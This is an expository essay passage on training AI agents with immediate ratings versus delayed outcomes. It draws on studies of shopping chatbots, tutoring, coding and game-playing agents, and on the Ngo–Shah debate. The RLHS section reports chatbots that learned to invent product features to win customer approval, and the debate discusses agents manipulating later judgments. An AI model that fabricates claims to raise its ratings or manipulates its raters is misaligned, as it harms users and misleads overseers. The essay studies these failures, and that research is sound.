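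Experts and models saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, so the comparison reflects both foresight and learning from results. It also doesn't show whether experts would have recognised the model's better choices if asked to rate them. But a rater who gave high marks only to the experiments that a leading expert would have run could have held Opus 5.5 back. The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while another model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment in its transcripts.

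In a separate test, Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well models could predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. Using the previous score as the prediction gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale, and random variation between runs made an error of at least 0.21 unavoidable. The models' average error was about halfway between those figures. Experts didn't take this test, but it shows how much an immediate rating may miss about a result, even one that arrives within hours.

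### What a 60% rater can teach

A rater who is right only slightly more often than chance can still be useful if a developer can combine many independent ratings. The table gives the probability that a majority picks the better of two actions.

| Each rater's accuracy | 1 rater | 5 raters | 25 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |
| **50%** | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
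| **40%** | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

If each rater is right 60% of the time, adding raters makes up for individual errors. At 50% accuracy, adding raters doesn't help, and below 50% it makes the wrong answer more likely to win a majority vote.

These figures assume that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each rater is right 75% of the time on 70% of comparisons, but that a shared preconception reduces this to 25% on the other 30%. Average accuracy is still 60%, but a majority vote of 25 raters is now right only 70% of the time, because it is wrong on nearly all the comparisons the preconception affects. Adding a thousand raters wouldn't raise this above 70%. Users rating advice they have just received, or students rating a teacher, could share such preconceptions.

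Independent raters who are each 60% accurate would be unlikely to produce Wen and colleagues' result. A majority vote of five such raters would be right 68% of the time, and would have less than a 1% chance of scoring 49% or lower on 45 pairs. Either the specialists were individually close to chance on these pairs or they made many of the same mistakes. There is some evidence of shared mistakes, since Wen and colleagues found that mathematically complex ideas that didn't work often misled people.

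The same threshold appears in training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a checker that sometimes approves bad answers and rejects good ones. They summarise its quality as

J = approval rate for good answers − approval rate for bad answers

When J is positive, their theory predicts that the model will eventually become as accurate as it would with a perfect checker, only more slowly, as long as it sometimes produces good answers at the start. If half its answers are good, and the checker approves 60% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones, then J is 0.2 and the model learns at a fifth of the full speed. When J is 0, the model learns nothing, and when J is negative, bad answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues saw the same switch from improvement to decline when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code with artificially corrupted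 rewards.

In the restaurant example, raters gave the clarifying question 0.5 and the guess 0.7. If those numbers are approval rates, J is −0.2, so training removes the question. J might be positive for the same raters on most of the assistant's other decisions, so their average accuracy can be fairly high while training steadily removes one useful habit.

Random errors can still do damage when labels are scarce. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly flipped some of OpenAI's human step labels. The checkers that directly output a score were highly sensitive to the flipped labels, while those that write out their reasoning first were robust to them. Random flips have no common direction, so this robustness may not extend to mistakes that raters share.

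Accuracy also matters more when the action gap, the difference in long-run value between the options, is large. A rater who is right 60% of the time but gets every important decision right may be a better teacher than one who is right 80% of the time but misses the important ones. Wen and colleagues' headline scores count every pair equally, so they don't show whether a rater's errors fall on the important decisions.

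Developers could test raters on past decisions with known results, as Wen and colleagues did, and stop relying on them for the kinds of decision where they do no better than chance. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the mistakes they share. Testing them would let developers use some information about outcomes to choose raters, without rewarding the agent for its own later results.

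## Which tasks reveal their quality only later?

The quality of advice, teaching and software often becomes clear only after somebody has used them. In one experiment, a shopping assistant trained on immediate ratings earned almost perfect satisfaction scores, but its customers ended up worse off than if they had bought nothing. In another, students who practiced with an AI chatbot solved more problems but then scored lower on an exam taken without it. A delay makes a task hard to rate only when raters can't tell, at the time, which action will turn out better.

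### What makes a task resist immediate rating

The simplest obstacle to judging work immediately is that its effects may be delayed. A gardener prunes an apple tree in January, and the owner picks the fruit in September. If the owner rates the work on the day of the pruning, they can see only whether the tree looks tidy. An experienced grower could judge the cuts that same afternoon, so the delay makes ratings unreliable only when the rater can't predict the harvest.

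Some faults exist from the start, but the rater can't see them. If an electrician leaves a loose connection behind a plastered wall, the work is already bad when the customer pays for it. The fault may stay hidden for years, but an inspector with the right instrument would find it at once.

The value of an action can also depend on what other people do next. A job applicant who doesn't know the employer's budget may ask for a high salary and get it, get a compromise or lose the offer. The outcome of one negotiation is weak evidence of whether the demand was sensible, because reckless demands sometimes succeed and sensible ones sometimes fail. A rater would have to see many similar negotiations to tell the reckless demands from the sensible ones.

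The result may also be obvious but hard to trace to one action. Suppose a web page takes eight seconds to load because 200 changes each added 0.04 seconds. Raters would find nothing wrong with any single change, and they couldn't tell from the slow page which one to mark down.

A mathematics lesson has all of these problems. The exam is months away, the teacher can't see what a student has understood, the student may not practise, and dozens of other lessons affect the grade.

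### Advice that pleases before the purchase

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated customers who were choosing a product, a restaurant or an online course. Each setting had ten categories, such as televisions or Italian restaurants. In every conversation, the customer chose among three options, each with a price and eight features, and had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see all three descriptions, but the customer couldn't and had to ask. Some descriptions left out a feature, so the chatbot sometimes had to say that the information was missing.

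The researchers scored each conversation by what the customer ended up with, which they called true utility. Buying something that failed the requirement scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying something suitable scored

lowest price of any suitable option / price paid

If televisions at $1,438 and $1,860 both have 8K resolution, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

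The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models from Meta. Most of the "human" feedback came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer, decided what to buy, and judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. Each setting had 10,000 of these comparisons for training. To check the simulated judge, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people to compare the shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model every time. But ten scenarios is a small test, since a judge that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still match all ten about one time in nine.

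The judge compared the two conversations as soon as they ended in the immediate feedback condition. With hindsight simulation, a language model first simulated the purchase, and the judge chose only after learning whether the product met the requirement. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm widely used in RLHF. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback during training | Satisfaction | True utility |
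|---|---|---|
| **Immediate** | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| **After an outcome simulated by the 70B model** | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| **After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own 7B model** | 0.49 | 0.12 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while true utility fell. No purchase can score below −1, so an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the one feature they needed. The chatbots had learned to invent product features. In one conversation, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended a $1,010 television as the cheapest with 8K resolution, although its description didn't list a resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly recommended a $1,438 television.

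The restaurant and course settings showed the same pattern with Llama-3-8B. The pattern also held with DPO, a training method that learns directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model. With DPO, Llama-2-7B reached a true utility of −0.51 on immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight. Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO, perhaps because PPO keeps generating new replies during training, which gives the model more chances to find claims that please the judge.

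The effects also extended beyond shopping. Before training, Llama-3-8B was right 57% of the time on a test of spotting made-up answers. Training on immediate feedback about shopping lowered this to 50%, while after training with hindsight it was 58%.

Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the rating depends on. A customer who rates the advice immediately has to predict how the purchase will go and bases that prediction on what the chatbot just said, so the chatbot can raise its rating by raising the customer's hopes. A simulated outcome is based on the product's description rather than the chatbot's claims. The simulator may be wrong, but the chatbot can't influence its mistakes, which would explain why even the 7B model's simulations were good enough to produce a positive utility.

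The simulation does have to run long enough to include the consequences that matter. Liang and colleagues prove that if the judge sees N steps of what follows, the difference in value between two policies can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20 and less than 0.05 when N is 50. A buyer can tell whether a television has the right resolution by looking at it once it is delivered, but judging a course whose benefits come over a career would need a much longer simulation.

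### What real customers thought

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online for ten shopping scenarios and randomly assigned each person one of two Llama-3-8B chatbots. Participants chose questions from a menu, read the chatbot's prepared answers, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

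| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating before learning the outcome** | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| **Rating after learning the outcome** | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| **True utility** | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| **Regret (returned the product)** | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to anyone who trains on immediate feedback. People rated the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, so a developer who had only those ratings would have slightly preferred the one that misled its customers. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but had no detectable correlation with it for the other. A customer who is satisfied with an honest assistant usually has good reason to be, but training an assistant to maximise satisfaction weakened that connection.

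Training with hindsight corrected only the faults that the outcome revealed. In one case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained this way mentioned a suitable one for $950 but not another for $770, so the customer paid $180 more than necessary. A judge who learned only that the racks were adjustable would have had no reason to complain.

Raters in this experiment missed the bad advice more because they lacked information than because its effects came later. A rater with the product descriptions could have caught a false claim about 8K resolution immediately, without a simulation. So the results are strong evidence against training on ratings from the people being advised, but much weaker evidence against training on immediate ratings from well-informed people. Giving raters the facts also avoids the objection that hindsight feedback restores part of the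 incentive that immediate feedback was meant to remove.

### Teaching that pays off in the next course

Exam results are the closest thing teaching has to a product description, but they can be a poor guide to what students will be able to do later.

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses. Everyone in introductory calculus has the same syllabus and exams. Each professor marks one exam question for all students, so a generous marker can't favour their own class. Students then have to take Calculus II and several engineering courses, even if they did badly in the first course or plan to study history.

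Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' results in the introductory course and, separately, in the later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised those results by only about 5% of a standard deviation. The professors who did well on one measure were generally not the ones who did well on the other.

Students tended to give higher evaluations to professors who raised their current results. Across professors, evaluations had a rank correlation of +0.36 with current results and −0.31 with later results. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in the evaluations and seventh for current results. Senior professors scored about 0.7 standard deviations below lecturers for current results and about 0.7 above them for later results.

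Carrell and West can only speculate about the reason. Less experienced teachers may stick closely to the material on the exam, which every professor saw in advance, while more experienced ones may spend time on ideas that help students later. The negative relationship between current and later results is also uncertain. The rank correlation was −0.68, but the main statistical model estimated a much weaker relationship that could have been zero. It is safer to conclude that a professor's current results are a poor predictor of later ones than that raising grades now lowers them later.

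Current exam results, like student opinions, failed to show which teaching helped students later, even though the results were objective and hard to manipulate. An AI tutor trained to raise these exam scores would have a verifiable reward but could still learn to teach in a way that doesn't help students a year later. Training on outcomes avoids this problem only if the outcomes are measured late enough.

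### Practising with an AI tutor

A controlled study of AI tutoring found a similar reversal within a single lesson. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each 90-minute session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without help. Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had either an ordinary chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 or a version given the teachers' solutions and told to give hints instead of answers.

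| Compared with books and notes | Practice score | Exam score without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary chatbot** | +48% | −17% |
| **Chatbot that gave hints** | +127% | No detectable change |

Students with the hint-giving chatbot scored higher than those with the ordinary one, both in practice and on the exam. Students with the ordinary chatbot also outscored those with no AI in practice, but they did worse than them on the exam. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, adds that students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving one wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. The message students most often sent to the ordinary chatbot was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only about half the time.

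Later studies have had mixed results. In a course on mathematical proof, *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) compared students who got access to AI help early in the term with students who got it later. Earlier access raised homework scores, but on the next exam without AI the two groups averaged 70.0 and 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by another team in which AI help improved performance in mathematics and reading but reduced people's persistence and performance on later tasks without it.

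Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit instead. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed a randomly chosen group to use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, that group averaged 7.2 percentage points more than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later the lead was 3.9 points, just short of statistical significance. The two groups rated their own knowledge almost the same, so the students allowed to use AI hadn't noticed their gain, much as the students in Turkey hadn't noticed their loss.

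The way students used AI seems to matter. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had AI do the work for them submitted essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of students without AI. When they wrote alone a week later, they did slightly worse than that group. This is weak evidence by itself, because only a handful of students used AI this way and they chose to. But Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using AI for hints or explanations, and this raised later test scores in four of them.

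Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* describes a three-month study of chess clubs in which students who could get help from an AI tutor on demand improved less than half as much as a comparison group. Hamsa Bastani, one of the researchers, says students rely too much on such help even when they understand that it harms their long-term development. If these students rated each reply by how much they wanted it at that moment, their ratings would reward the tutor for giving answers, even if they knew those answers would slow their learning.

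### Code written and code used

Software developers record their work in detail, so researchers can compare early measures of output with later ones. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases (packaged versions that users can install).

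Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't grown in any of the four. The measured gain from the tools would have been six times as large in commits as in releases, and total use would have shown no gain.

The smaller rise in releases doesn't show that the extra code was bad. Demirer and colleagues attribute it mainly to bottlenecks, because people still have to review the code, combine it and launch the product. The value of a commit depends on what those people do next. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which wouldn't show up in a count of releases.

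*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about quality. The study followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The average number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, rose from 21.2 per developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study's main estimate attributes a 46% increase to AI use and the rest of the rise to company-wide changes. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature.

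So the extra code wasn't bad enough for coworkers to remove it quickly. But they remove only code whose faults they notice, and people were checking a smaller share of it. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. He and his colleagues say their quality measures are short-term and miss many defects and maintenance problems, and they don't rule out harm that appears later.

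The two studies are compatible. Both found a large rise in activity, but He and colleagues didn't measure how much customers used the new code, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Neither study compared ways of training AI, but they do show that rewarding coding agents for commits, accepted changes or code that survives two weeks could be quite different from rewarding them for useful software.

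### Early signals that stand in for late results

Waiting for late results is slow, and the system may be out of date by the time they arrive. *StudentBench* (2026) cites both reasons for measuring only immediate gains, not retention, from tutoring for the GRE, a graduate admissions test. It found equal gains from AI and human tutoring.

A surrogate measure is an early signal that stands in for a late result. Suppose a company wants to train an AI tutor to improve year-end exam results. It could give earlier students a few new problems the day after a lesson, wait for their exam results, and fit a formula that predicts those results from their answers. The formula could then score each new lesson after a day. This suits one-step training because the formula is based on earlier students' results, so the tutor's own later results never affect its reward. The models that learned from past results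 to predict which research ideas would work could also serve as surrogates.

A surrogate works if the early signal contains everything the action reveals about the late result:

expected result, given the signal and the action = expected result, given the signal alone

The formula works only if lessons that lead to the same answers the next day also lead to the same exam results on average. Otherwise, it gives equal scores to lessons of unequal value.

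One way to fail is for the action to affect the late result without affecting the signal. Carrell and West divide a calculus professor's effect on later courses into two parts:

effect on later courses = ρ × effect on current course + effect not visible in current course

ρ measures how much of a professor's effect on current results carries over to later courses. It is estimated at −0.14, though the true value could be zero. At −0.14, a professor who raised current results by 0.05 standard deviations would be expected to lower later results by 0.007 standard deviations. Current results accounted for almost none of the real differences between professors in later courses, so they would have been almost useless as a surrogate for later results.

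A surrogate can also fail because the action changes the relationship between the signal and the result. Students who do well in practice normally do well in exams too, but in Bastani and colleagues' study, practice scores stopped measuring what students could do alone when they used the ordinary chatbot. The chatbot raised practice scores by 13.7 points out of 100. If a formula fitted to students without AI predicted half an extra exam point for every extra practice point (an invented figure), it would have predicted an exam gain of almost 7 points. Exam scores fell by 5.4 points instead.

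Training makes this kind of failure more likely, because it reinforces whatever raises the signal, including behaviour that was rare or absent in the data behind the formula. A surrogate that predicted well on past data can therefore fail once a developer trains a system on it. For example, customers' immediate ratings were informative about one of Liang and colleagues' chatbots but not about the one trained to raise them.

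Developers can guard against this by following a random sample of cases to the end and checking whether the formula still predicts the results. If it doesn't, they can refit it or stop using it. They can also choose signals closer to what they care about. For example, in the Turkish school, a few closed-book questions after practice would have shown the ordinary chatbot's effect the same day.

### Where an immediate rating is enough

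Immediate ratings work well for tasks whose result is complete and visible when it is rated and doesn't depend on what anyone does next. These include correcting the grammar of a sentence, turning a list into a table and shortening a paragraph. Checking a line of algebra is another such task, which helps explain why judging one step at a time reduced capability so little in the experiments on school mathematics.

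The rater also needs the right information. Someone who reads both French and English can rate a French-to-English translation immediately, while someone who reads only English can judge its fluency but not its accuracy. Shopping advice becomes easy to rate once the rater has the product descriptions.

Some actions with delayed consequences are easy to rate because people already know from experience what tends to follow. For example, a rater can approve, without waiting for an accident, when a coding agent copies a database before changing it.

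Responses to the same request can be easy or hard to rate, depending on what the person wants from them. Someone who asks an assistant to shorten a paragraph can judge the result by reading it, but someone who asks it to shorten a job application wants an interview and has to wait for the employer's reply.

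## Can an agent trained this way become better than its rater?

An agent trained on immediate ratings can become faster, more consistent and better at finding good actions than the person who rates it. But this training won't reliably teach it a strategy whose first step looks like a mistake to the rater. How much this limits the agent's capability depends partly on whether the rater works alone or has AI systems to help.

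### Ngo's objection

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, published an essay arguing against one-step training, and Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied in the comments. (Shah later worked with Farquhar and colleagues on MONA, as its senior author.)

Ngo's main objection was that one-step training makes the rater do work that outcome training leaves to the agent. The designers of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, only needed a rule for deciding who had won. If they had trained it on ratings of individual moves, someone would have had to understand the advantages of each move before AlphaGo could learn to play it. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. The rater has to foresee every method the agent is supposed to learn, and so may need to be considerably more intelligent than the agent.

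Ngo gave the example of an agent that sends an email. In one-step training, the rater has to decide immediately whether the email was good. In outcome training, the rater can put off judging it by giving a reward of 0, then give a high or low reward when the reply arrives. The algorithm passes the credit back to the email, so the rater never has to reconsider it.

Longer and more detailed plans demand more of the rater. Suppose an agent in a simulation makes particular nuts and bolts for a rocket that it will assemble months later. To reward the right ones, the rater has to know which parts the finished rocket will need. Outcome training only requires someone to check whether the rocket flies.

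Ngo accepted some limits to this argument. It applies less to agents that only propose ideas, such as scientific theories. If a plan takes decades, nobody can wait for the result, so any training method has to rely on predictions of it. Ngo also said one-step training would look more competitive if credit assignment over long periods turned out to be a major bottleneck.

### Shah's reply

Shah agreed that rating actions would be a significant handicap if people could specify the right reward for outcomes. But someone has to predict long-run effects either way, because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. Shah didn't want to leave that prediction to an agent that might not choose what people consider good. Ratings also solve the credit assignment problem for the agent. It can learn a fixed score for each action, whereas an agent that learns from outcomes has to work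 with estimates that keep changing during training.

Both agreed that perfect ratings and perfect rewards contain the same information. Ngo's essay gives a formula for turning any set of ratings into rewards that make the same actions best under outcome training:

reward = rating of the action − γ × highest rating available in the next situation

In the restaurant example, let γ be 1 and suppose a perfect rater gives 0.4 for guessing the number of diners, 0.9 for asking, and 0.9 for booking correctly after the user replies. The formula gives asking a reward of 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and the correct booking a reward of 0.9, for a total of 0.9. Guessing ends the task, so its reward stays at 0.4. Both forms of training teach the assistant to ask.

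The conversion also preserves the rater's mistakes. If the rater gives 0.7 for guessing and 0.5 for asking, asking gets a reward of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, and the total for asking and then booking is 0.5. Outcome training on these rewards would teach the assistant to guess, just as one-step training on the ratings would. The choice between outcome training and one-step training therefore depends on which kind of feedback people get wrong more often, and how badly.

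Shah's main argument was that a small error in a reward for outcomes can make a catastrophe the best way to earn that reward. A small error in ratings of actions is unlikely to do the same, because the rater would have to approve of the steps leading to the catastrophe. Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which an agent had learned to drive in circles to collect points. A person rating each action wouldn't have approved of the circling.

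As Shah acknowledged, a person rewarding results would probably have stopped the boat too, so the example mainly supports using human feedback instead of an automatic score. Shah's claim is also about catastrophe rather than competence. The error bounds for one-step training show that slightly wrong ratings can greatly reduce performance, so a rater's small mistakes might make an agent useless without making it dangerous.

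### Waiting for the reply to the email

Shah suggested that a rater could let the agent finish, look at everything that happened, and then rate each action separately. The rater would read the reply before rating the email. Ngo answered that this gives up the protection that was supposed to justify the loss of capability, because a misleading final state would win approval for the actions that led to it. A defender of one-step training can't use delayed ratings to keep the agent competitive and also claim that the agent has no incentive to manipulate later judgments.

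Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation over a certain number of actions, the rater should judge the agent before it takes that many. But Shah thought a fair comparison should give both methods the same information, so if people wait until the end of a run to give rewards, they should also wait to give ratings. Ngo later revised the essay to treat delayed ratings as a separate option called semi-myopia, which loses less capability but leaves more room for manipulation. Semi-myopia relies on hindsight feedback, so it doesn't show what immediate feedback can achieve.

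Shah and Ngo eventually agreed on where they differed. Shah thought people could judge actions without estimating how good the consequences would be, since people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. Ngo thought that if an agent could find new strategies, the rater would have to predict and evaluate the outcomes, and might as well look at what actually happened. Shah agreed that this would probably be true if the agent were more intelligent than its overseer, but expected the overseer, with help from AI, to be the more intelligent one. Ngo replied that the answer would depend on how such help works in practice.

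### Move 37

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international Go titles, by four games to one in March 2016. In the second game it played Move 37, which baffled top players and looked like a blunder until they recognised it as brilliant after the game. Farquhar and colleagues write that such a move would be "difficult, if not impossible" to get from their method, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

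Professionals rating the game live would presumably have given Move 37 a low mark, and one-step training on their marks would have made AlphaGo less likely to play such moves. Once they had seen the rest of the game, they could recognise the good result and even the good idea behind the move, but they could not see its value in advance.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue more generally against relying on what they call human prejudgement, where a rater judges an action without seeing its consequences. They write that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the rater undervalues. They accept human feedback that reports a consequence, such as someone eating a cake and saying whether it tasted good. An expert who judges only the recipe is predicting how the cake will taste. Silver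 and Sutton expect feedback from eating the cake to produce better recipes in the end.

### Learning from people and learning from results

AlphaGo Zero, a later version, provides a more systematic comparison. Earlier versions first learned from thousands of games between people, according to DeepMind (2017), while AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network with the same architecture to predict expert moves from recorded games.

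The second network, trained on human moves, predicted the expert's move 60.4% of the time, more often than any earlier system it was compared with. It was also better than the self-taught network at predicting who would win professional games. But the self-taught network, AlphaGo Zero, beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

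This result is stronger evidence against copying people than against learning from their ratings. A network that copies experts' moves learns their mistakes too, and gets no credit for a better move they didn't play. But a rater can approve of a move they would never have found. Nobody rated moves in the experiment, so it doesn't show how good the network could have become by learning from ratings.

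An agent that starts with human data can also surpass human play if it then learns from results. AlphaGo Master used the same training algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it learned from human games first, and its designers gave it some hand-built knowledge of Go. It won all 60 of its online games against top professionals, then lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11.

Part of AlphaGo Zero's own training resembles one-step training. In every position, the program spends about 0.4 seconds searching through 1,600 simulated continuations. The network then learns to give each move the probability that this search gave it. The search therefore rates single moves slowly but well, and the network learns to produce similar ratings immediately.

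AlphaGo Zero's fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move, without search. A 200-point lead on this scale means about a 75% chance of winning. The network's rating was close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that had beaten the European champion using search. With search, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185. The network had therefore learned a great deal from the slower search that evaluated its moves in training, but it did not fully replace that search.

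But the judge itself depended on outcomes. The search used the network's estimate of who would win, which the network learned to make from the results of finished games. As the estimate improved, so did the search, which then gave the network better moves to learn from. A human rater's understanding of Go wouldn't improve this way between rounds of training unless the rater also studied the results.

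### Chess moves rated by an expert

In one chess experiment, the rater was excellent but the student never learned from the results of its own games. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program at the time, rate every legal move in every position. For each move, Stockfish looked ahead for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning after it. The resulting 15.3 billion ratings would have taken a single copy of the program about 24 years to produce.

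The student was a neural network that learned to predict the rating of a move from the position. When it played, it predicted a rating for each legal move and chose the move with the highest one, without exploring continuations. The training was supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, but had the same objective as one-step training on forward-looking ratings. The student's planning came entirely from what it had learned about Stockfish's judgments.

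| Player | Searches ahead during play | Elo in a tournament among programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Student with 270 million parameters** | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| **Stockfish as the rater, 50 ms per move** | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| **Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position** | Yes | 2935 | 100% |
| **Leela Chess Zero, value network only** | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| **Leela Chess Zero with search** | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

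The student reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It couldn't have done this by memorising positions, since almost every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. One-step training can therefore produce play that looks far-sighted when the rater's scores reflect enough foresight.

The student remained well below its rater, however. By the usual Elo formula, a 412-point gap means it would score about 9% against Stockfish at the rater's setting. Its Lichess rating was also about 600 points lower against programs than against people. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable and that programs may be better at exploiting the student's occasional tactical mistakes.

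Some of the gap probably came from how well the student learned the ratings rather than from the ratings themselves. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same set-up but changed how the network learned each rating, spreading it over neighbouring values instead of treating it as a single category. With this change, the student matched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, on puzzles, even though AlphaZero used search.

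One of the student's weaknesses came from the ratings. Stockfish rated every move that led to a forced win at 100%, whether the win took three moves or thirty, so the ratings didn't favor moves that finished the game sooner. The student sometimes switched between winning plans without completing any of them, and occasionally drew or lost. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose the move when all of the student's top five moves looked almost certain to win.

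The two Stockfish settings also show that rating every option is inefficient. A position has about 30 legal moves, so spending 50 milliseconds on each takes roughly as long as spending 1.5 seconds on the whole position. But Stockfish played 224 points better when it could divide its time freely, presumably because it could spend less on obviously bad moves. A human rater who gives every action equal attention may waste effort in the same way.

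Ratings did give the student more to learn from than examples would have. In tests, a smaller network solved 83.3% of puzzles when trained to predict the rating of every move, and 65.7% when trained to copy only Stockfish's best move. Most of this advantage seems to come from having more data, because each position provides about 29 ratings but only one best move. When Ruoss and colleagues gave the methods equal amounts of data, the advantage largely disappeared.

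Without search, Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that learned from self-play, did somewhat better than the student. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a newer Leela network also plays at grandmaster level without search. But these results don't isolate the effect of training on outcomes rather than ratings, because Leela can also see the earlier moves in a game and its designers have adapted it to chess. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that Ruoss and colleagues were testing how well a network could learn to imitate a search program, not trying to build the strongest player.

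Ruoss and colleagues say that a student trained this way is unlikely to outperform its rater by much. If Stockfish misjudges a position, the student's training gives it no way to correct the error. Stockfish is far better at chess than any person, so the experiment shows that a student can reach grandmaster level when its rater is well above that level. A student that fell equally far short of a human grandmaster's ratings would be a much weaker player.

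### How a student can beat its rater

Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless claim that their method can produce superhuman agents. They prove that an agent can do at least as well as the expert who rates it, and sometimes better. The proof assumes that the expert rates each action by correctly predicting the total reward if the agent takes that action and the expert then finishes the task.

The expert's usual action is always one of the options, so the highest-rated action must be at least as good. The same is true at every later step, so replacing the expert's usual action with the highest-rated one can never lower the expected total. Farquhar and colleagues say this gives a one-step improvement on the expert, whereas perfect imitation gives none.

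Suppose a task has 20 decisions, and an expert carelessly makes the wrong choice in 10% of them, losing 5 points out of 100 each time. The expert scores 90 on average. If the same expert correctly predicts the effect of each choice when asked to rate it, an agent that always takes the higher-rated option scores 100. Even the best human experts make careless mistakes, so an agent trained on their ratings could become superhuman by avoiding them.

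The theorem assumes that the expert's predictions are correct, which is the hard part. If the expert chose wrongly because of a misconception, the ratings would reflect it and the agent would learn it.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how large the improvement will be. An expert who imagines taking over after the first step will still mark that step down if it needs a follow-up the expert would never attempt. Similarly, raters marked down the clarifying question when they knew the assistant would ignore the reply. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend that, in many cases, the rater predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues. This allows plans the rater couldn't carry out, as long as the rater can see why they would work.

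### When judging is easier than producing

This recommendation relies on the idea that people can evaluate plans more easily than they can make and carry them out. Suppose a model writes a good answer to a difficult question only 2% of the time, and a rater who couldn't write one approves 90% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones. In each round, the model learns to produce answers in the proportions that the rater approved. The result depends on why the rater approves bad answers:

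| Why the rater approves 10% of bad answers | Good answers at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Random mistakes** | 2% | 16% | 62% | 94% |
| **One persuasive kind always gets approval** | 2% | 16% | 14% | 13% |

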